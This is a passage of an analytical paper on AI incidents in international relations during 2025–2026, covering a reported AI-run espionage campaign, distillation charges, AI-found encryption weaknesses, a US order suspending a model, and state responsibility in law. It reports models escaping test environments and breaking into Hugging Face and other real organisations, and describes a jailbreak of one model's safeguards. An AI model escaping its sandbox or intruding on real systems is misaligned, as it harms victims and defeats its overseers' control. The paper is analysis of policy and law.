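In *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic accused China of sponsoring a group of hackers, which the company called GTG-1002. The hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The company detected the operation in mid-September, then closed the hackers' accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities before telling the public on 13 November.

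Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check who was responsible. China denied involvement, but the matter was not at the top of Beijing's agenda. The Chinese foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), opens with financial talks with Germany and a question about Japan's policy on nuclear weapons. China was then in a much more serious dispute with Japan over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. Trump and Xi had also agreed a trade truce two weeks earlier, which gave Washington a reason to avoid a diplomatic confrontation over a company's report.

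The dispute over copying lasted longer because the US government took it up. It concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights. Companies commonly distill their own models, but American AI companies forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

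In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was distilling its models. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made its own accusation against China in April. On 22 July a senior White House official said that Moonshot had copied an Anthropic model, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on the subject.

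The US advisory on AI distillation accused six Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" campaigns since at least late 2024, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) adds that the agencies listed the American models each company had allegedly targeted. They also described how the companies had routed their requests and shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and disputed DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure.

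Beijing answered both charges in general terms. When a reporter asked about Moonshot on 23 July, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China's AI came from self-reliance and shared development, and that turning technology and trade into political tools served nobody. *白宫高官指责月之暗面复制美国大模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, records that a reporter at the same press conference asked why China was holding live-fire exercises in the Taiwan Strait a day after meeting American officials in the Philippines. Lin referred the reporter to an earlier announcement and did not connect the exercises with AI.

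In September his colleague Mao Ning was somewhat sharper and told Washington to stop smearing China. But she also said the two countries should cooperate more on AI and appealed to the consensus between their leaders, who were due to meet that month. Stan notes that neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, any of the six companies rebutted the specific allegations. A vague denial lets both governments keep talking, though it doesn't settle whether the charges are true.

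Once American security agencies had repeated the companies' complaint, the US government could no longer treat it as a private commercial dispute. If the agencies had relied on poor evidence from a company, correcting the mistake would have embarrassed the government as well as the company. A false accusation of something more serious than copying, such as an attack on a power grid, could be dangerous for the same reason.

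### Intrusion: the escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents in August and September, according to CNN and The Indian Express. In each case, a model meant to attack a test system entered a real one. There is no sign that any government ordered the intrusions.

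These incidents come closest to the kind of act that could start a crisis. A foreign victim that suspected an intelligence service would have to be persuaded that an AI system had chosen the target and that the company had not meant it to. It was easier for Kruger to identify who was responsible for the Jameson Raid, because Jameson led his own column across the Transvaal's border.

It is not entirely clear whether any of the victims was foreign. Hugging Face is an American company with headquarters in New York, but three French entrepreneurs founded it and it has a large office in Paris. In October the European Commission, the European Union's executive, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had hit any organisation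 based in the EU. This suggests that the companies' public accounts had not settled the question.

No public record shows a government protesting to Washington about the intrusions. The EU questioned the companies directly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the act, had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

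Stanciuc reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. The companies have a plausible defence, because the act exempts research and the models escaped during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed the act's scope as soon as the inquiry became public. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

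European regulators have this option because OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products in the EU. China has much less leverage of this kind, since neither company officially offers its models there. If one of their models broke into a Chinese bank, the Chinese government could not threaten the company's sales in China and would probably raise the matter with the US government. An incident that a regulator could handle in an allied country might therefore become a diplomatic dispute in a rival one.

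Chinese officials took notice of events abroad. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, as saying that high-profile incidents and the speed of AI development had pushed the subject up Beijing's list of priorities. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that AI agents attacking computers without human oversight would rank very high among the government's concerns. Tse also thought Beijing saw AI much like electricity or the car, as a useful technology that regulation could manage. If he is right, a Chinese official would be more likely to see an escaped model as an industrial accident than as the first move in a struggle for dominance, though the reaction would also depend on whose computers the model had entered.

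### Disclosure: weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found these separately over the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

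Much of this cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product takes far too long to be practical. A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut to the solution. Unlike the software flaws that Mythos found, it cannot be fixed by correcting a line of code, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to switch to another one. Anthropic and OpenAI said the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

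The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December three American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that these did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to the new algorithms immediately. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Three days after the announcement, the companies acknowledged that the discoveries were theirs.

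The gap between the two announcements allowed rumours to spread. *刚刚，OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手声明* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes how cryptocurrency traders panicked at talk that AI had broken the internet's encryption. The price of bitcoin fell by about a third, from nearly $59,600 at Tuesday's close to $40,000 at one point early on Saturday. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had written that people should assume the problem could affect every system using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption. When asked whether one widely used form of RSA had been broken, he replied that there were worse things, and later deleted the reply.

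#### Allied governments

Britain learned of the discovery from the US government through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. When asked who had made it, he referred questions to the NSA. Britain kept its timetable, which requires the most important systems to move to the new algorithms by the end of 2030. Whitehouse stressed that this deadline was not optional, but he saw no immediate threat.

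*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australia joined the American and British calls for a faster transition. Independent specialists similarly advised firms to upgrade sooner and spend more on security, but not to panic, according to The Straits Times' *'Don't panic'* (2026).

The warning went smoothly between allies because they already shared secrets and trusted one another's assessments. Whitehouse did not need to persuade the public that the NSA was telling the truth, because his own agency could vouch for the discovery. No rival government is known to have received a similar briefing.

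#### Beijing and Moscow

The first Chinese coverage was calm. *两大AI巨头联合声明* (2026), which the newspaper 新快报 reposted from the state broadcaster's finance channel, summarised OpenAI and Anthropic's joint statement without official comment. *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明* (2026), from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), was also neutral but longer, and included the companies' remark that American laboratories were not the only ones doing research, which a Chinese reader could take as a reference to China.

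*Anthropic и OpenAI опубликовали совместное заявление об уязвимостях интернета* (Карпенко, 2026), published on Russian state television's website, also summarized the companies' joint statement straightforwardly. It linked the statement to an earlier comment by Eldar Murtazin, a Russian telecoms analyst, who suspected that the US authorities wanted to force new security standards on companies. This suspicion has some precedent, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened a long-standing belief that the NSA had put a back door in an American standard for generating random numbers. A Russian or Chinese official might therefore hesitate to follow the companies' advice to take the steps the NSA had laid out.

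There were no reports of an official reaction from Beijing or Moscow by 6 December. This means little so soon after a Saturday announcement, and both governments may prefer to examine their own systems before commenting.

China has reason to worry because the US government knows what the weaknesses are, and the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. The companies withheld the dates of their discoveries, so China cannot tell how long the US government has known. Changing algorithms would protect China's future messages but not any old ones that a foreign agency had intercepted and stored. Whitehouse tried to reassure the public by saying that criminals would probably not be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security", but that phrase might worry a rival's intelligence service.

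In September Jia Zijian, founder of the Singapore company Inspired AI, had already told AFP that his greatest fear was a model that could crack important passwords or national security codes. He thought the United States would feel exposed if China had such a model, and that China would feel the same if the United States had one and Chinese defences were weak.

The companies defended their research by saying that early discovery gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Both arguments seem sound for a weakness that others could find soon, but a rival cannot learn from them whether the people who found it first have used it.

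In a smaller disclosure in September, a group of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, that could easily compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. The group had not released the worm. AFP found both concern and pragmatism about AI among people in Shanghai, where one man thought the news might be good because it would get the flaw fixed. The disclosure does not seem to have led to a diplomatic protest, even though WeChat is part of daily life for most people in China.

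### Leaks and thefts

No leak or theft of a frontier model is publicly documented as having alarmed a foreign government. The nearest precedent is the leak of Meta's first Llama model, which the company offered only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on an internet forum. Two American senators wrote to Meta about the risk of misuse, but no foreign government is known to have complained. The model was well behind the best models of its time, and Meta openly released its successor a few months later.

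Prosecutors have dealt with thefts of other AI secrets. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while he was building ties with Chinese firms. The files described how to run the machines that train models but did not contain a model.

Someone may have stolen a frontier model even though no case is publicly known. A spy service would keep quiet about the theft, and the company might not notice it or might not want to tell its investors. A theft could calm a rival state by narrowing the gap in AI capability and still alarm the government of the company that lost the weights.

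### Friction or crisis?

The table applies the three conditions of a crisis to these episodes, with the Norwegian rocket for comparison. The entries are judgements based on public evidence, and private fears may have been greater than that evidence shows.

| Episode | Threat to basic values | Short time to respond | Expectation of fighting | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Some American legislators saw one | No | No | Market losses and bans on the app |
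| Espionage report, November 2025 | Little sign of one | No | No | A Chinese denial |
| Charges of copying, 2026 | To America's technological lead | No | No | An official advisory and Chinese protests |
| Intrusions, summer 2026 | To the security of computer networks | No | No | EU inquiries and possible fines |
| Encryption weaknesses, December 2026 | Probably, to secret communications | Months or years | No sign by 6 December | Faster security upgrades |
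| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Yes, to Russia's survival | Minutes | Yes | Preparations for nuclear retaliation |

The episodes involving AI companies caused friction between states, but no government seems to have expected them to lead to armed conflict. Investors lost money, diplomats complained and regulators had more work.

None of the six episodes, including Mythos, became a crisis, but that is weak evidence that the next one will not. If each episode independently had a 10% chance of becoming a crisis, the probability that none would do so was 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Even if the chance was 39%, all six would have passed without a crisis about one time in twenty. The count therefore rules out only a very high risk, and how governments contained each episode is more informative.

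The responses to releases and accusations seem to show resilience. Governments used familiar measures, such as app bans, trade measures and routine denials, even when other disputes were under way. In July 2026 the foreign ministry answered questions about Moonshot and live-fire exercises near Taiwan on the same afternoon, and neither side linked the two subjects. Planned meetings between Trump and Xi also helped, as they had with Mythos. Governments arrange such meetings partly to have a reason for restraint.

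Luck probably played a larger part in the intrusions. The companies had not meant their models to attack any real organisation, so they had no policy to keep the models away from a Chinese ministry or a Russian power company. Most of the known victims were private organisations, and the most prominent was an American firm in the same industry, which understood what an AI agent was. An intrusion into a rival state's military network would have been much more likely to cause a crisis, especially if the network's operators had discovered it before the company did.

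It is too early to judge the effects of the disclosure about encryption. They depend on what the weaknesses allow an attacker to do, how soon China and Russia can find them themselves, and whether either comes to believe that the United States has been reading its secrets in the meantime.

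## How far can governments control their AI companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses in encryption before they told the public, so officials could influence what came out and when. Home governments don't always get that much warning, and warning is only one kind of control. A government may be able to learn about a model before its release, delay the release, stop a company from offering a model already on sale, recall copies the company no longer holds, or control what the company says in public. It can have some of these powers without having them all.

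### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. American and British government testers examined Fable before the launch, according to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington.

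Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

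The government acted after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had uncovered only a few minor flaws. The company later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, any capability the order kept from China was already available from a Chinese company.

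Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are quick because they need no public consultation. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the responsible bureau, said they also need no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

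The order's legal basis was weaker than its effect suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

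It is also doubtful that querying a model on an American server counts as receiving an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using software remotely did not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but in 2016 it said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

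A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Anthropic complied but objected publicly. A company can win in court and still lose months of sales, so a legally doubtful order may work as well as a lawful one while a crisis lasts.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable remained unavailable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. Lutnick removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, according to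 *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

### What Washington can learn and delay

Ten days before the order on Anthropic, Trump signed a much less restrictive executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and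 some industry officials wanted 14.

The executive order expressly rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary the reviews are after what happened to Fable. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote. This suggests that Washington could delay a release just by asking, at least when the company had just seen a competitor lose its best product.

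Officials also learn about models through testing agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and after the June order it promised them earlier access, technical staff and computing power.

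Outsiders know less about the framework that followed the executive order. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to settle it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump in September to publish it. Companies and officials may have good reasons to keep test methods secret, but a foreign government that cannot read the rules cannot tell whether Washington approved a launch, objected to it or only heard about it.

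On 29 September, Trump signed a further accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

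The accord does address a gap in the other arrangements. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped during a test that a pre-release review would not necessarily have covered. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies run their models. The new controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If they work, they might prevent the kind of intrusion that could most plausibly alarm a rival. But the government will depend on auditors whom the companies choose and pay, and on incident reports that arrive after the event.

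### What a company may say and refuse

American law gives the government little power over what a company announces. The Constitution protects speech, and courts are especially reluctant to forbid a publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge did bar a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Officials would have much more trouble suppressing an executive's boast that a model will decide the balance of power, because it contains no technical secrets.

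Governments can still ask companies to act voluntarily. The New York Times reported that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research and wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their joint statement, though they said they had restricted access to the findings. They were free to refuse a request, but both knew from June how quickly the government could turn to stronger measures. The companies and the government did not visibly disagree about what to tell the public. The White House said on 3 December that the six companies in the accord had joined officials in repeating the government's reassurance about the discoveries.

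The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude shows how far a company can refuse its government's demands. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. The government instead gave up Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that the Pentagon meanwhile signed agreements with seven other firms, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX.

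The government punished Anthropic by withdrawing its business, but Anthropic kept its restrictions. The withdrawal also removed much of the government's influence as a customer.

The quarrel also raised doubts about the motive for the June order. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models from other developers. EFF, a civil liberties group, thinks the administration singled out Anthropic arbitrarily. The alarm over Fable may have been sincere, but foreign governments had some reason to wonder whether the order was motivated by the quarrel rather than by security.

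### China's powers over its companies

China legally requires AI companies to accept oversight that the United States mostly requests. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

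A Chinese technical standard issued in 2024 requires a company to assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to socialist values, discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Officials therefore learn much more about what a chatbot will say about the Communist Party than about whether it can hack into a bank.

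The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train and test a powerful model without registering it. It is unclear whether the registration procedure would apply to a company that only posted a model's weights on a foreign website.

The party has other ways to influence companies. Many private firms have party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, an AI company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the deal, reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country, and in April 2026 ordered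 the purchase undone.

Beijing has acted quickly against companies in other industries, which suggests it could do the same to an AI developer. In October 2020 Jack Ma, founder of the payments company Ant Group, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later they halted Ant's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi within days of the company's listing in New York, though existing users could keep using it. Such examples give Chinese executives strong reason to avoid embarrassing the government, even without an order.

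Companies still seem to make many decisions themselves. They choose their research, set their prices and, as far as outsiders can tell, usually decide when to release a model and whether to publish its weights. There is no public sign that officials delayed DeepSeek's R1. However, informal instructions would leave few traces, so foreign governments may underestimate the state's role in a release as easily as they overestimate it. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that Beijing could restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

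The table gives a judgement on how much of each power the two governments have.

| Power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| To know in advance | Considerable, through voluntary testing | Strong for public chatbots, less certain for internal models |
| To delay | Informal, but effective with GPT-5.6 | Strong for services offered in China |
| To stop | Effective within hours for models on company servers, on disputed legal grounds | Strong, with few legal obstacles |
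| To recall | None once weights are public | None once weights are public |
| To govern speech | Weak in law, with some influence by request | Strong |

### Halting a product or preventing an alarm

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the Fable affair that a government can withdraw a frontier model at any time by administrative order, if customers use it through the company's servers. On this view, the state can already control these companies, so a home government that leaves a dangerous product on sale has chosen to do so. The speed of the withdrawal supports this view. Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's letter the same evening, whereas Chamberlain's messengers caught up with Jameson but could not turn him back.

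The opposing view is that such powers take effect too late to prevent an alarm. Fable had been on sale for three days when the order came. If its launch had frightened Chinese officials, switching it off would not have erased what they had learned, and might have confirmed their fears. On the day the controls ended, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. A foreign intelligence service would find that comparison harder to dismiss as marketing than the same comparison from a company.

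Published weights strengthen this objection. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that export controls work poorly on software, which people can copy and share at almost no cost. In the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but programmers spread it anyway through academic papers and free software, and the government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000. American export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. The Biden administration's short-lived control on model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, covered only closed models.

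A government may still have a little time to act between the announcement of a model and the release of its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July, American and British government testers reported that the model had completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. During those eleven days, Beijing could have forbidden the release, and Washington could have asked Beijing to do so. But Washington was already studying the model, so blocking the release could have limited K3's spread but not prevented alarm.

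The late-arrival argument seems right about how a crisis would start, but the case for state control is more convincing about how one might end. If a hosted American model were attacking Chinese computers, Beijing would want it switched off, and Washington could probably arrange that the same day once it knew which model was responsible. Only advance knowledge and a willingness to delay would help against an alarming announcement, and in the United States both still depend largely on companies' cooperation.

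Although government testers in two countries had studied Fable before its launch, Washington changed its mind within three days because of what researchers at Amazon had found. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard process for judging such findings and of any remedy milder than a shutdown. With a milder remedy, officials could have restricted the disputed function while they checked Amazon's report, without telling the world that they considered the model too dangerous for foreigners.

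## Is a state answerable in law for what its AI companies do?

A government may not be responsible in international law for what a company's model did, even if it can switch the model off within hours. A foreign victim must show either that the company's act counts as the state's own or that the state broke a separate duty to prevent it. Few alarmed leaders would wait for a legal opinion, but whether the state is responsible affects what they can demand from the home government and which forms of retaliation other states will accept.

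### When a company's act counts as the state's

Most lawyers start from the articles on state responsibility in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001). The Commission is a group of legal experts who draft and codify international law for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts often rely on them. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. According to a draft of the Commission's commentary (International Law Commission, 2001), responsibility in this sense comes only from wrongful acts, although other rules may require a state to pay for harm it caused lawfully.

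No general rule of international law forbids releasing a powerful model or boasting about one, so a government could order one of its companies to do either, and frighten a rival, without breaking that law. Intrusions into foreign computers, however, may violate the victim state's rights.

States answer for their own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces, but not normally for private people or companies, even those registered on their territory. Owning a company does not by itself make a state responsible for what it does. When a state-owned Iranian oil company seized property, a tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible, because nobody had proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure. A 1% state holding, like the one in ByteDance's subsidiary, would be very weak evidence that the state was responsible for the company's actions.

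The Commission's articles contain three exceptions that could apply to an AI company. Article 5 covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while it is doing so. If a railway company has police powers, for example, its arrests count as acts of the state but its ticket sales do not. Likewise, if a statute authorised an AI company to screen visa applicants, the screening would count as an act of the state, but running its chatbot would not.

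Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but refused to treat everything the contras did as American conduct. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed abuses. The contras' general dependence on American money and weapons did not meet this test.

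In *Tadić* (1999), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding individual criminal guilt, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for states. A Pentagon contract therefore falls well short of making the United States legally responsible for an AI company's acts, even if China finds the contract suspicious.

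Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards if it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran. It did attribute the continued occupation to Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and decided to prolong it to put pressure on Washington. Praise alone would usually not count as adoption. But a president who learned that a company's model was inside a rival's network and decided to keep it there as leverage would come close to doing what Khomeini did.

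### The duty to prevent harm

Iran was responsible for the first days of the embassy seizure too, because it had failed to protect the building. In this kind of responsibility, the state answers for its own failure to act, and the private act is not attributed to it. The standard of care, called due diligence, requires a state to make a reasonable effort but not to guarantee the result.

The best-known early case arose from the American Civil War. In 1862 a private shipyard near Liverpool was building a warship, later named the *Alabama*, for the Confederacy. The American consul collected evidence, and the American minister in London passed it to the British government. The papers sat for several days with a law officer who had fallen ill. Before the order to detain the ship arrived, it left on what its builders called a trial run. It took on its guns abroad and captured or destroyed more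 than sixty merchant ships.

Britain and the United States agreed in 1871 to let five arbitrators decide the claims. The two countries' rules required a neutral government to use due diligence to stop anyone from fitting out a ship if it had reasonable ground to believe the ship would make war on a friendly state. In 1872 the arbitrators ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold. They held that a government must take more care when the risk to others is greater, and they rejected Britain's argument that its own law gave it too little power to act. An American official who defended the government by saying that Congress had never passed a law on AI testing would be making much the same argument.

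In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct. It said that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal also limited the smelter's emissions and required instruments to record them.

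The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty people died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, although it never established who had laid the mines. It inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about them. The court said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. It also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when the Royal Navy later swept the channel without permission, partly to collect evidence.

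#### Does the duty apply to computers?

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from twenty states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. One was that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A second group explained in 2021 that a state that knows of such an act, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to end it. The group did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks, and said that notifying a state does not by itself make it responsible for the act.

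Okwori (2026), in *The Obligation Within the Obligation*, reports that Israel, Canada and Britain regard due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. France, Germany and Japan have said it is binding. Sceptics can point out that governments would hardly have called a norm voluntary if they had thought it was already law. Supporters of a binding duty can reply that the *Corfu Channel* rule was general, and that nobody has explained why computers should be an exception.

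Okwori goes further, arguing that states can meet the duty only if they monitor networks and infrastructure, but acknowledges concerns about privacy and about what poorer states can afford. A general duty to monitor seems hard to reconcile with what the experts agreed in 2021. A narrower duty might be more acceptable for AI. Luo (2026) suggests that states could meet due diligence duties, where these apply, by regulating the companies that rent out computing power. These companies can identify their customers, keep records, watch for certain uses and cut off access. There are also far fewer of them than there are users of AI models.

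### The rule for outer space

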